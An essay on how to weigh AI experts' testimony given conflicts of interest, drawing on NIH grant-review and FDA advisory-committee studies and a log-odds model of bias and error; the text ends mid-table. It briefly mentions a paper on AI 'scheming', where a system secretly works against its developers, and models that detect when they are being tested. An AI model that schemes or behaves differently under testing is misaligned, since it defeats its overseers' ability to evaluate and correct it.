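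Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes his farewell message, which described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". The sensitive findings included estimates of how many jobs AI might replace, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Both articles rely on a WIRED report that relied partly on unnamed sources. If the report is accurate, OpenAI's published economic research is more optimistic than its economists' opinions. Readers do not know what the unpublished research found, so they cannot correct for this by discounting the optimistic papers.

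### The influence of colleagues

People also pick up opinions from those around them. Transformer describes researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area whose friends, colleagues and partners work at the AI companies and at the nonprofits that scrutinise them. These ties can make people too relaxed about AI or too frightened of it. The article quotes a paper on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly works against its developers. According to the paper, concerned researchers in a tight-knit community may read too much into signs of rogue behaviour.

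Access to secrets can make people worse at listening. Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger that officials with high security clearances keep wondering what other people would think if they knew the secrets too, and eventually stop learning from anyone without a clearance. Some AI safety researchers see the same problem at their own companies. They complain that staff overrate what they learn inside and trust methods that work today over arguments about how those methods might fail later. They also say that typical employees have often underestimated how fast AI would progress, despite having the best view of it.

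These are anecdotes. A company could test for the effect by asking new staff the same questions about AI risk before they start and two years later. That would separate people who changed their minds from people who already agreed with the company when it hired them.

### Should safety staff hold shares?

The influence of money is even harder to isolate, since most company staff both own shares and have colleagues who own them. AI companies pay staff substantially in shares, including those who help decide whether a new model is safe to release. If those people find a danger that stops the release, their own shares will probably lose value.

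Some people in AI safety have therefore proposed that companies pay risk evaluators in cash rather than shares. Young companies often pay staff in shares to save cash, but few employees evaluate risks, so the extra cost would be modest.

One objection to paying evaluators in cash is that shares make their warnings more convincing. When evaluators call for a halt that could cost them a fortune, their colleagues can see that they mean it. Colleagues may also accept the decision more readily if the evaluators are losing money too. Supporters of cash pay reply that a company should respond to the size of the risk, not to how much the evaluator gives up.

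The objection also applies only to warnings. Owning shares in the company makes an evaluator's warning more believable, but it makes a finding that a model is safe less believable. Evaluators at a company that keeps releasing models presumably find them safe much more often than they issue warnings, and mistakes in those findings are the ones that expose the public to danger. Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares therefore seems better, although they would still have a salary to lose.

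A philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI system, Claude, decided to accept shares for the time being. He thought the technology had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and he acknowledged that employees with shares lose money when they choose safety over sales. He weighed this against what the money could do for charity, his family and his freedom to choose later work. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares fall. That should reduce the pressure on him, but outsiders can't check how well it works.

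Another Anthropic employee argued that shares hardly matter compared with social surroundings, and suggested that living in Berkeley or San Francisco has perhaps ten times as much effect on a person's views. The employee could not recall ever thinking about share value while pressing for safety measures that would cost the company money. Critics answered that people do not notice everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that outsiders were entitled to doubt the claim. The employee had pledged half of their shares to charity, but a pledge does not remove the stake, because donors also want the price to rise.

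Even if the employee is right about the relative size of the two effects, that is a weak argument for paying evaluators in shares, because a company can change how it pays them more easily than it can change who their friends are.

People who stay at the companies can better defend their choice by pointing to what they can do there. They can run safety experiments on the most advanced models, argue against a release before it happens, and show competitors that a precaution is not a large burden, and outsiders can do little of this. But the benefits are hard to verify, since much of the work is confidential and staff at competing companies all make the same claim. A commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* finds it worrying that people at so many AI companies think their own employer would use its power better than whoever replaced it, although two rivals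 cannot both be better than each other.

The chance to influence an AI company from within may be a good reason to work there, but it does not make an expert a more reliable source. It may make them less reliable, because influence depends on colleagues' goodwill, and criticising the company in public reduces that goodwill.

### Testimony against interest

Testimony against interest is a statement that harms the speaker's interests if others believe it. A shareholder, for example, has little reason to call the company's models dangerous if they are safe. So the probability of the warning if the models are safe, the denominator in Goldman's ratio, is small, which makes the warning stronger evidence. Listeners can give it this extra weight only if they can tell what the speaker stands to lose. With AI they often can't, because a warning about a system's power can also advertise the system.

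Warnings from chief executives are the hardest to interpret. In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, told PYMNTS (*Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*) that new models cost billions of dollars to train and that most business customers do not use the newest ones. A slowdown would thus save the leading companies money and could bring rules that hurt their cheaper competitors. Vice-President JD Vance said the companies' requests for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

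*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* replies that Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013, long before he had a company to promote. This is good evidence that he did not invent the fear to sell shares. It doesn't show that his essay goes against his own interests, because he could profit from it even if he sincerely believes what it says.

Companies' actions are more informative than essays because actions such as pausing training cost money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, and that Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training. However, OpenAI also had a security failure to deal with.

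Signing the July letter was less of a professional risk for most signatories than it might seem. The letter asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would need, but it did not ask for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so employees of either company who signed were agreeing with their employer. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and Altman told a podcast that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

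The letter also says that AI companies may soon automate AI research, which investors would be glad to hear, and that the results could become impossible to control, which would please them less. Only the second claim is testimony against interest, and it is worded mildly. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction, complained that the text was "softpedaling". Vague wording helps to collect signatures, so some signatories may be more afraid than the letter suggests. Coxon says that, in his experience, senior people at the companies choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit to more fear in private.

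Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees took a clearer risk by signing a different open letter, which urged limits on military uses of AI. Their employers were reportedly negotiating at the time to take over an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signers were therefore opposing something their employers seemed about to do. But the letter was mostly about how governments should use AI, so it provides little evidence about how dangerous the systems are.

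Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. He was in his seventies, so leaving his job was probably a small sacrifice. He was risking more with his reputation. Few scientists would lightly suggest that their life's work could end in disaster, although the suggestion also makes the work seem enormously important. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* presents him as an expert with no tie to a major AI company, which was true only after he resigned.

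Kokotajlo had more to lose. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. According to the same essay, refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. His willingness to give up that much for the right to speak is hard to explain unless he meant what he later said. Such clauses also make the silence of other former staff hard to interpret. Someone who signed and has said nothing since may be happy with OpenAI, or may be protecting their shares.

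Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before his shares would have become his to keep. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. His post, however, had more than 115 million views, and within a month he was testifying in New York. Such attention can advance a career, though he could hardly have counted on it when he resigned.

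His sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he says. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because he also told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He had seen some worrying things at work, such as models that detect when someone is testing them, but his central claim is a forecast that the pressure to race will lead companies to cut corners.

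Testimony against interest also addresses only one of the five routes. People who give up a fortune are not speaking for the money, but they may still have picked up their fears from their friends, in which case their sacrifice would be just as sincere.

### Former employees as witnesses

Former employees have seen the inside of a company and no longer depend on it for a salary, but their knowledge goes out of date. Coxon spoke to the New York council only four weeks after leaving. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, so by the time of his Senate testimony in September 2026 he probably knew little more about its newest models than other outsiders did. His forecasts may still be good, but they are no longer based on private information.

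People who leave an AI company can still have ties to it. Some former employees keep their shares, as Coxon did with OpenAI's. Others are still bound by the kind of confidentiality agreement that employees complained about in their 2024 letter. Former employees can also acquire new interests to protect, such as a reputation for giving warnings or a nonprofit that needs donors.

Former employees who speak out about AI risk are a small and unusual group. leogao guesses that very able people who care mainly about money leave OpenAI after a few years, either to retire or to start companies. Such people have little reason to testify about AI risk. Testimony from ten alarmed former employees would therefore be poor evidence that most people who leave are alarmed, though each may have something important to report.

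Former employees are most useful as sources on how a company behaves. They can describe who reviewed their papers, how many people worked on safety, and what happened when someone objected to a launch. Fortune's sources said that OpenAI gave its staff just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, a model it released in May 2024. A claim like that stays relevant after the model is obsolete, and other employees or company records can confirm or refute it. Former employees can say much less about whether the next model is dangerous, because most people who have seen it still work for the company.

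## When a biased expert is still the better guide

A company engineer who owns shares may play down the dangers of a new AI system, but may also have watched it run for months. A university researcher with nothing to gain may have seen only the published test results. Either could be badly wrong, so a legislator should rely on the one whose errors are likely to be smaller. A simple statistical model can compare the two.

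### A model of bias and error

Think of an expert's estimate as the sum of three parts:

estimate = truth + bias + individual error

Everyone in a group shares the bias, which might come from the stock they own, their colleagues or the way their company hires. Individual errors vary, and are as likely to make an estimate too high as too low.

Suppose the estimate is the chance that a particular AI system will help someone carry out a serious cyberattack within a year. Percentages are awkward here, because subtracting a bias of five points from an estimate of 3% gives an impossible answer. The usual solution is to work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

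log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability

A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or log-odds of about −1.39. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so the resulting probability stays between 0% and 100%.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose legislators know that insiders understate the odds by a factor of 2.25, which is a bias of −0.81 in log-odds. An insider puts the chance of an attack at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 2.25 gives odds of 1 to 4, so the legislators should read "10%" as 20%. The bias does no harm because the legislators know its size and can remove it.

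In practice, listeners will know the size of the bias only roughly. Insiders might understate the odds by a factor of 2.25 on average, but by much more on some questions and not at all on others. This uncertainty remains after a listener subtracts the average. It is usually measured by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In this example, the insiders' shared bias has a variance of 1, so the listener's correction is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7 in the odds. Insiders see unpublished results, so their individual errors have a variance of only 0.25. Outsiders are assumed, for now, to have no shared bias, but they know less, so their individual errors have a variance of 2.25.

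If a listener averages the estimates of n experts from one group, and their individual errors are unrelated, then:

expected squared error = variance of shared bias + (variance of individual error ÷ n)

For one insider this comes to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and for one outsider it is 2.25, so the insider is the better guide despite the conflict of interest. Neither gives a precise estimate. If the true chance of an attack is 20%, a typical insider's corrected estimate would fall between about 8% and 43%, and a typical outsider's between about 5% and 53%.

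Consulting more people from each group favors the outsiders. Averaging two insiders gives the same error as averaging two outsiders, 1.125. With ten people, the error is 0.225 for outsiders and 1.025 for insiders. Three outsiders would do better than any number of insiders, because averaging cannot bring the insiders' error below 1.

A legislator who can hear from one insider and one outsider should use both estimates. The best weights are inversely proportional to the expected squared errors, about 0.64 for the insider and 0.36 for the outsider. If the two experts' errors are unrelated, the combined estimate has an error of about 0.80, lower than either expert's alone.

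The comparison so far has unrealistically favored outsiders because it ignores the mistakes they share. If none of them can see a company's incident logs, they may all miss the same danger, or all imagine one that the logs would rule out. Suppose 0.81 of their variance comes from this shared ignorance and 1.44 from individual error. A single outsider is no worse than before, but ten together now have an error of about 0.95, and their lead over ten insiders almost disappears.

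| Number of experts | Insiders | Outsiders with unrelated errors | Outsiders with shared ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 0.225 | 0.954 |
| Limit as the number grows | 1 | 0 | 0.81 |

If the outsiders share gaps in their knowledge, a listener has to consult at least seven people from each group before the outsiders are collectively more accurate than the insiders. Adding ten more outsiders to the first ten reduces the error only from 0.95 to 0.88. Adding ten insiders instead reduces it to about 0.49, as long as the insiders' bias is unrelated to what the outsiders are missing.

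### When discounting works

In this model, discounting a biased expert is better than ignoring one. Even if the variance of the insiders' bias were 9, so that a listener's correction could easily be wrong by a factor of 20 in the odds, one insider paired with one outsider should still get about a fifth of the total weight. Including the insider would reduce the error from 2.25 to 1.81.

However, the listener has to know about the stake. Taking the insider's 10% at face value adds the square of the average bias, 0.66, to the insider's error, raising it from 1.25 to 1.91. In this example the insider would still be a better guide than the outsider, but if the average bias were above 1, the outsider would be better.

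Discounting can also fail if experts expect it. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, a draft study of research grants, Li (2013) analyses an adviser who cares about a project's quality but also gains privately if a committee funds it. The adviser can lie to the committee without penalty. Li shows that the committee can use the advice if the private gain is below a certain threshold. Above it, the recommendations carry no information and the committee funds nothing.

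Another invented example shows why. Suppose projects vary evenly in quality from 0 to 10, only the adviser can see their quality, and the committee could spend its money elsewhere on something worth 6. An unbiased adviser recommends every project above 6. An adviser who privately gains 2 from each funded project recommends every project above 4. Those projects are worth 7 on average, so the committee should still follow the advice, even though some of them are worth less than 6. If the private gain is 4, the adviser recommends everything above 2, and the average falls to 6, no better than the alternative. If the gain is any larger, the committee does better by ignoring the adviser. Even the best projects then go unfunded, because the adviser cannot credibly identify them.

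An AI company that says its new model is safe is in a similar position. If it would say so about almost any model, legislators learn almost nothing from the claim, however well they understand the company's incentives. A penalty for false statements would help, as would evidence that the company could not have produced if the model were dangerous.

Averaging does not remove a bias that respondents share, so a survey of 1,000 employees can be very precise and still wrong. After a few insiders have given their estimates, the next person to consult should be someone whose errors have a different source.

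Readers don't need to discount an argument for its author's bias if anyone can check it. If an AI company's employee publishes instructions that make a released model help with a cyberattack, other people can try them, and the employee's shares in the company don't affect the result. But if the employee reports that the company tried 1,000 such attacks and all of them failed, readers have only the employee's word and should discount it. Checkable evidence can still mislead if a company publishes only the part that favours it.

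Most legislators cannot run the test themselves, but they can rely on someone else to run it. That person only needs to know how to repeat a test, and such people are much easier to find than people who can forecast what AI will do.

### What grant reviewers got right and wrong

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, faces the same tradeoff when it awards grants. Committees of working scientists score the applications, and NIH funds them almost entirely in order of score. Reviewers who work on the same subject as an applicant can judge the proposal better, but may also want their subject to get more money.

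Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured both effects. The detailed figures here come from the 2013 draft, which links almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them. The two effects are distinguishable because reviewers who favour their own subject help every applicant in it, while reviewers who have better information about it help strong applicants and hurt weak ones.

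To tell these apart, Li needed to know how good the proposals were, including the ones NIH rejected. Scientists who apply for large NIH grants have often nearly finished the research already, so many publish it even if they don't get the money. Li matched application titles with articles by the same scientists and measured quality by the articles' later citations. She counted only articles that came out too soon for the grant to have affected them.

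Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Better scientists get more citations, so closeness and quality tend to go together. To separate them, she used the fact that permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones. She compared applicants reviewed at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members.

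Each additional permanent committee member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would have. But the committees were also better at recognising good work by these applicants. Li reports a correlation more than 50% higher for applicants who were close to at least one permanent member.

Overall, the better information improved funding decisions slightly more than the bias harmed them. Li estimates that if committees had treated these applicants like any others, the quality of NIH-funded research would have fallen by 2% to 3%. In the published abstract, Li writes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at about 3%.

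This is the best evidence that a biased expert can be the better guide, because Li measured the quality of the decisions as well as the bias. The advantage is small, though, and the estimate relies on citations. If scientists in a well-connected field cite one another heavily, favouritism towards that field can look like good judgment. The calculation also leaves out the research that people who never apply might have done. Li told the American Economic Association that a clubby field could put off students from minorities or rural institutions.

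The bias may not run in the same direction everywhere. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment in which reviewers who were intellectually closer to the applicants gave them harsher evaluations. These reviewers may have seen more of the flaws, or been judging their rivals. Marking down their scores on the assumption that close reviewers are always generous would have made those evaluations less accurate.

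### How drug advisers vote

Financial stakes are more common on the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. The committees vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the FDA makes the final decision. For many years the agency has granted waivers that let some experts with financial ties take part.

At a 2005 committee meeting on three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller, advisers who had received consulting fees from at least one of the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without such ties. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

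That meeting was exceptional. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one adviser disclosed a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings, and the FDA seldom excluded anyone because of a conflict. At the 76 meetings where the researchers could analyse votes on specific drugs, removing every adviser with a conflict would not have changed any outcome.

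Lurie and colleagues then compared how individuals voted at meetings where advisers disagreed. Advisers with any financial conflict were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as those without (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). If 60% of advisers without a conflict voted for a drug, about 66% of those with one would have. The article mistakenly describes this figure as a 10% greater likelihood that the meeting as a whole would favour the drug, but the calculation compares individual votes.

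Advisers with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely to support the drug, even though its approval could hurt the company that paid them. Advisers with ties to the drug's manufacturer (the sponsor) seemed less likely to support it, with a ratio of 0.74. But only 11 meetings were suitable for that calculation, and the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39, so they may actually have been more likely to support it.

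Lurie and his co-authors worked with Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. The FDA disputed their interpretation and paid a consulting firm, Eastern Research Group, to extend the study. The resulting report, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), covered votes at 172 meetings up to early 2008 and included committees on medical devices and biological products. The ratios were closer to 1 this time: 1.07 for any conflict, 1.13 for ties to a competitor and 0.85 for ties to the sponsor. None was statistically significant. Removing the advisers with conflicts would have changed seven of 139 outcomes, but only one would have switched from yes to no. Of the other six, four would have become ties and two were ties that would have been broken.

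The second study also found a weakness in one of the original tests. Lurie and colleagues had found that removing advisers with conflicts made the vote margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. But many votes were unanimous. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug, removing three advisers with conflicts reduces the margin from 12 to 9, even if the conflicts changed nobody's vote. When Ackerley and colleagues repeated the test without the unanimous votes, removing advisers with ties to the sponsor made the margin less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

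The FDA had an interest in defending its committees and Public Citizen in criticising them, but there is little reason to discount the numbers. The votes are public, and the FDA's consultants, using Public Citizen's data, largely reproduced the original results. The two sides still disagreed about how to interpret them. The FDA argued that advisers who voted for a competitor's drug were voting against their own financial interest, which suggested that money had not corrupted them. Lurie and colleagues suggested instead that a tie to any drug company may go with a friendly attitude to the whole industry. If so, advisers who took money from rival companies would share a bias and would not correct for each other.

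Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. This was a much larger set of votes than the earlier studies had used, and she separated ties that they had combined. Advisers whose only financial ties were to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it, compared with advisers who had no ties. For advisers with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the ratio was 1.16, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Advisers who served on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had almost five times the odds of voting for it.

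The logarithm of each ratio is a bias in log-odds, which the model can use directly. An odds ratio of 1.49 is a bias of 0.40, enough to move someone from a 50% to a 60% chance of voting yes. A ratio of 4.97 is a bias of 1.60, which would move the same person to 83%. A single discount for "ties to industry" would therefore be too small for a company's own board members and probably too large for people who consult widely.

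Companies may invite people onto their boards because those people already think well of the product, so the figures do not prove that the money changed anyone's mind. This hardly matters when deciding how much to discount a vote, since the vote leans the same way in either case. But if the payments did not cause the bias, stopping them will not remove it.

Pham-Kanter found no clear bias among people with ties to several companies, but a ratio of 1.16 does not rule out a moderate bias. The result also doesn't show whether working for several companies makes people more balanced or whether companies seek out people who were already balanced.

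None of the three studies measured whether the votes were correct. Li could compare reviewers' choices with later citations, but the FDA studies only compare conflicted advisers with the rest. If the conflicted advisers also understood the drugs better, some of the difference in voting could reflect knowledge, so the studies can't show whether a committee would make better decisions without them.

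### Could the FDA find experts without conflicts?

The case for keeping experts with conflicts is much weaker if equally good people without them are available. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, a study commissioned by the FDA, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) scored 124 committee members from 0 to 1 on their years of experience, years of clinical work, publications and citations. The 32 members who needed waivers for financial conflicts averaged 0.40, and the other 92 averaged 0.31. To close that gap with publications alone, an average member would have needed about 260 more.

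The result supports what McComas called the "shared pool" dilemma in *Conflicted scientists* (2005), in which government and industry want advice from the same scientists. But among members with waivers, those with the largest financial interests scored no higher than those with the smallest. A long list of publications also doesn't prove that someone understands the particular drug under discussion.

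The researchers then looked for people who could replace 17 members with waivers. In about 88 hours, they found 70 candidates. The candidates' average score was 0.54, well above that of the members with waivers, so a lack of people with enough general expertise was evidently not the problem.

Finding out whether the candidates had conflicts was harder. FDA staff searched their articles for disclosures and found that 30 of the 70 had declared none. In theory, those 30 were enough to replace the existing members in every field except pharmacology. But when the staff applied the same method to the 17 existing members, all of whom had conflicts, they found direct ties for 11 and indirect ties for two. Three of the other four had stated in print that they had no conflicts.

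If the search missed conflicts at the same rate among the candidates, about 48 of the 70 had a conflict and 22 did not. That would leave slightly more people than places, without accounting for whether they were willing to serve. The estimate is rough because it depends on a test of only 17 people. Ackerley and colleagues concluded that the chance of creating a committee free of conflicts was "speculative", and that trying would cost more and could delay decisions on public health.

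Critics drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007) reported that several public interest groups had told the FDA it could easily find qualified people without conflicts. One of them, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, also rejected the claim that members with waivers had greater expertise, according to Quality Digest's *FDA Could Find Independent Experts* (2007). The Project On Government Oversight (2011) complained to the FDA that a senior official seemed to favour looser rules even though the agency was having no trouble recruiting.

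The FDA may also have been looking in too few places. In *FDA Advisory Committees*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office, FDA officials said word of mouth was the best way to recruit. But it could produce only a limited number of nominations, and the reviewers thought wider outreach might have eased the shortage. Lurie and colleagues had found that people with conflicts accounted for 20% or less of attendances at seven of the 16 drug committees. The shortage thus seems to have varied by field and to have depended partly on how hard the FDA looked.

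### Should experts with conflicts be excluded?

Doctors argued about the principle in 2015, when the cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum questioned in the New England Journal of Medicine whether strict rules on industry ties did more good than harm. She argued that suspicion of industry often rested on assumption rather than evidence of harm to patients, and that critics overlooked what doctors and companies had achieved together. Excluding people with industry ties could also mean losing their knowledge.

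Three former senior editors of the journal, Robert Steinbrook, Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell, replied in the BMJ, comparing doctors who write about products with judges. Judges are expected to step aside from cases in which they have a financial interest, even without proof that they would rule unfairly, because their objectivity might suffer, perhaps without their noticing, and other people couldn't easily tell.

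Rosenbaum's argument is strong if the excluded expert knows something that nobody else does. Her opponents have a strong case if an equally good replacement is available, since excluding the expert then loses little, or if readers cannot estimate the bias. A doctor who reads a review of a new drug may not know how much to discount it, whereas a regulator can commission a second opinion.

The comparison with judges is less convincing. Courts can replace a judge because one judge's knowledge of the law is much like another's, but only a handful of people may know much about a rare disease. A witness might be a better comparison, because a court lets a witness with an interest in the case give evidence but not decide it.

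FDA rules already permit something similar. A limited waiver lets an expert join a committee's discussion without voting, so the other members can hear the expert's information and question it. This would not work if the expert's arguments biased the other members. Lurie and colleagues checked whether committees with a larger share of conflicted advisers were more favourable to drugs, and found no relationship. They still thought people with large conflicts should stay away, and said no court would tolerate jurors with this much bias.

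Steinbrook, who went on to direct Public Citizen's Health Research Group, told the FDA in *Optimizing the Food and Drug Administration's Use of and Processes for Advisory* (2024) that votes should remain a central feature of committee meetings. Lurie took the same position as president of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, whose summary of his testimony describes the effect in his 2006 study as "small". Researchers on both sides could measure that effect because the votes were public. If the FDA replaced voting committees with panels that only hold discussions, nobody could repeat these studies. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* that the agency increasingly relies on expert panels instead of advisory committees, and that two researchers think this may break the law on federal advisory committees.

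Rules that focus on scientists can miss other people with conflicts of interest. In Lurie's sample, 44 statements by patient groups mentioned an organisational conflict, and 32 of those acknowledged money from a company that the meeting could affect. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has focused less on such ties among the patient and consumer representatives on its committees than among the scientific members.

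### How AI differs from medicine

Medicine has many companies and many experts who do not depend on any one of them. A specialist can learn to treat a disease by treating patients, and can then judge a new drug without having worked for its manufacturer. This is why a search of publications could produce 70 plausible candidates in about two weeks of work. A similar search would find plenty of people who understand AI in general, but anyone with private information about a company would have a tie to it or depend on it for access.

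Bias is also harder to measure in frontier AI. Pham-Kanter could compare people who worked for one drug company with people who worked for several, across 379 meetings. Frontier AI has too few companies and too few formal votes for a similar comparison. Ties to two AI companies may also protect less against bias than ties to two drug companies, if staff move between the AI companies and have friends in common.

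Drug advisers share much more evidence than people who argue about AI. Before a committee votes, its members receive the results of clinical trials, and the FDA publishes much of this material. Advisers can discuss the same table of side effects whether or not they have taken money from the manufacturer. In AI, the company usually runs the most important tests and chooses how much to publish. In the model, this raises both the outsiders' individual errors and, because they all lack the same results, their shared ignorance. This is a reason to rely on insiders more than a medical regulator would need to.

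The difficulty of checking outcomes weakens the case for relying on insiders. Doctors eventually learn whether a drug harms patients, and Li could count citations a few years after a grant decision. Researchers can use such results to estimate how biased a group is and how much the bias varies. Without them, the correction for bias is a guess. No one has a record of insiders' past forecasts of AI catastrophe to compare with what happened, so the variance of their bias on that question could be far above 1. In the invented example, a single insider stops being a better guide than a single outsider once that variance exceeds 2.

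Sometimes it isn't even clear which way to correct for an expert's bias. A drug's manufacturer wants the committee reviewing it to vote yes, so people know which way the manufacturer's consultants are likely to lean. A warning about AI can help or hurt the company it concerns, and a legislator who misjudges which effect is stronger will make the expert's estimate less accurate by adjusting it in the wrong direction.

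For AI questions with quick answers, researchers could measure the bias much as Li did. They could ask insiders and outsiders to predict how often a new model will fail a given safety test, or how many serious incidents it will cause in its first six months, and compare the predictions with the results. A few years of such records would show how large the insiders' bias was on these questions and how much their private information improved their predictions. Legislators would then know how much to discount insiders' forecasts for many of their nearer-term decisions, though the same discount might not apply to forecasts of catastrophe.

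## Whether conflicts on opposite sides cancel out

AI companies tend to gain when people think their systems are safe, and AI safety groups tend to gain when people think the systems are dangerous. A legislator might conclude that there is no need to find an unbiased expert, since hearing from both sides may give a fair picture. Courts similarly hear from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer without expecting either to be neutral.

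Opposing conflicts of interest could cancel out in two ways. The legislator might split the difference between the two sides' estimates, which works only if their biases are about equal in size. Or the two sides might argue, each exposing what the other has exaggerated or left out, which works only if each can find out what the other is hiding. Neither method helps much on a question where both sides want the same answer.

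### What each side says about the other

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist who considers advanced AI a threat to humanity's existence, compares AI developers with the tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe. He argues that people whose careers and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. He also reports that when some researchers wrote a paper about deliberately malevolent AI, senior colleagues contacted them, worried about how it might affect funding for AI research.

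Yampolskiy also lists labels that sceptics have applied to safety researchers like him. Most, such as "paranoid" and "magical thinking", are about bad reasoning, but a few, such as "opportunism", are about motives. Kumar's complaint that academics build careers on finding fault with AI is a more careful version of the charge about motives. It applies to Yampolskiy too, since his reputation depends partly on his warnings.

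Both accusations may well be correct. A legislator would then have two biased sources, but could not infer that their biases are the same size.

### What averaging does to two biases

Take an invented example, using log-odds as before. Suppose the true chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack is 20%. One group overstates it by 1.5 in log-odds and says 53%. The other understates it by 0.5 and says 13%. The average bias is

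(1.5 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = +0.5

so a legislator who splits the difference in log-odds arrives at 29%. That is exactly as far from the truth, in log-odds, as the less biased group's answer. Hearing the second group has only turned an underestimate into an overestimate.

The biases would cancel if the legislator gave the first group a quarter of the weight and the second group three quarters. But anyone who knew enough to choose those weights would know how biased each group was, and could subtract the bias instead. Splitting the difference also rewards exaggeration, because a group that expects a compromise can shift it by making its estimate more extreme.

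Suppose instead that legislators subtract their best guess of each group's bias, and that the remaining uncertainty about each has variance v. If the two remaining errors have a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

(v + v + 2rv) ÷ 4 = v(1 + r) ÷ 2

| Correlation (r) | Variance of the average | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | The groups' errors are exact mirror images |
| −0.5 | 0.25v | The errors partly offset each other |
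| 0 | 0.5v | One group's error reveals nothing about the other's |
| +0.5 | 0.75v | The groups share some of their errors |
| +1 | v | The groups make the same error, so the second adds nothing |

The errors cancel completely only if the correlation between them, r, is −1, and it is hard to see what would produce that. An AI company may become more reassuring just before it sells shares to the public, but nothing makes safety groups more alarmed by the same amount at the same time.

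A positive correlation is easier to imagine, because two groups can lean in opposite directions on average and still make some of the same mistakes. If a company publishes a misleading test result that makes its model look more dangerous than it is, both groups' estimates will rise. The groups also share people. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, warned that most people could die if humanity lost control of AI. He said in the same announcement that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

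Consulting both groups is still worthwhile, because it halves the variance if their errors are unrelated. The votes of drug advisers with ties to several firms provided weak evidence of a similar benefit. But half the variance remains even then, and the benefit shrinks as the groups share more of their errors.

### Which way the stakes point

Whether the two sides' interests are opposed at all depends on the question.

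| Question | What helps AI companies | What helps safety groups | Are the stakes opposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
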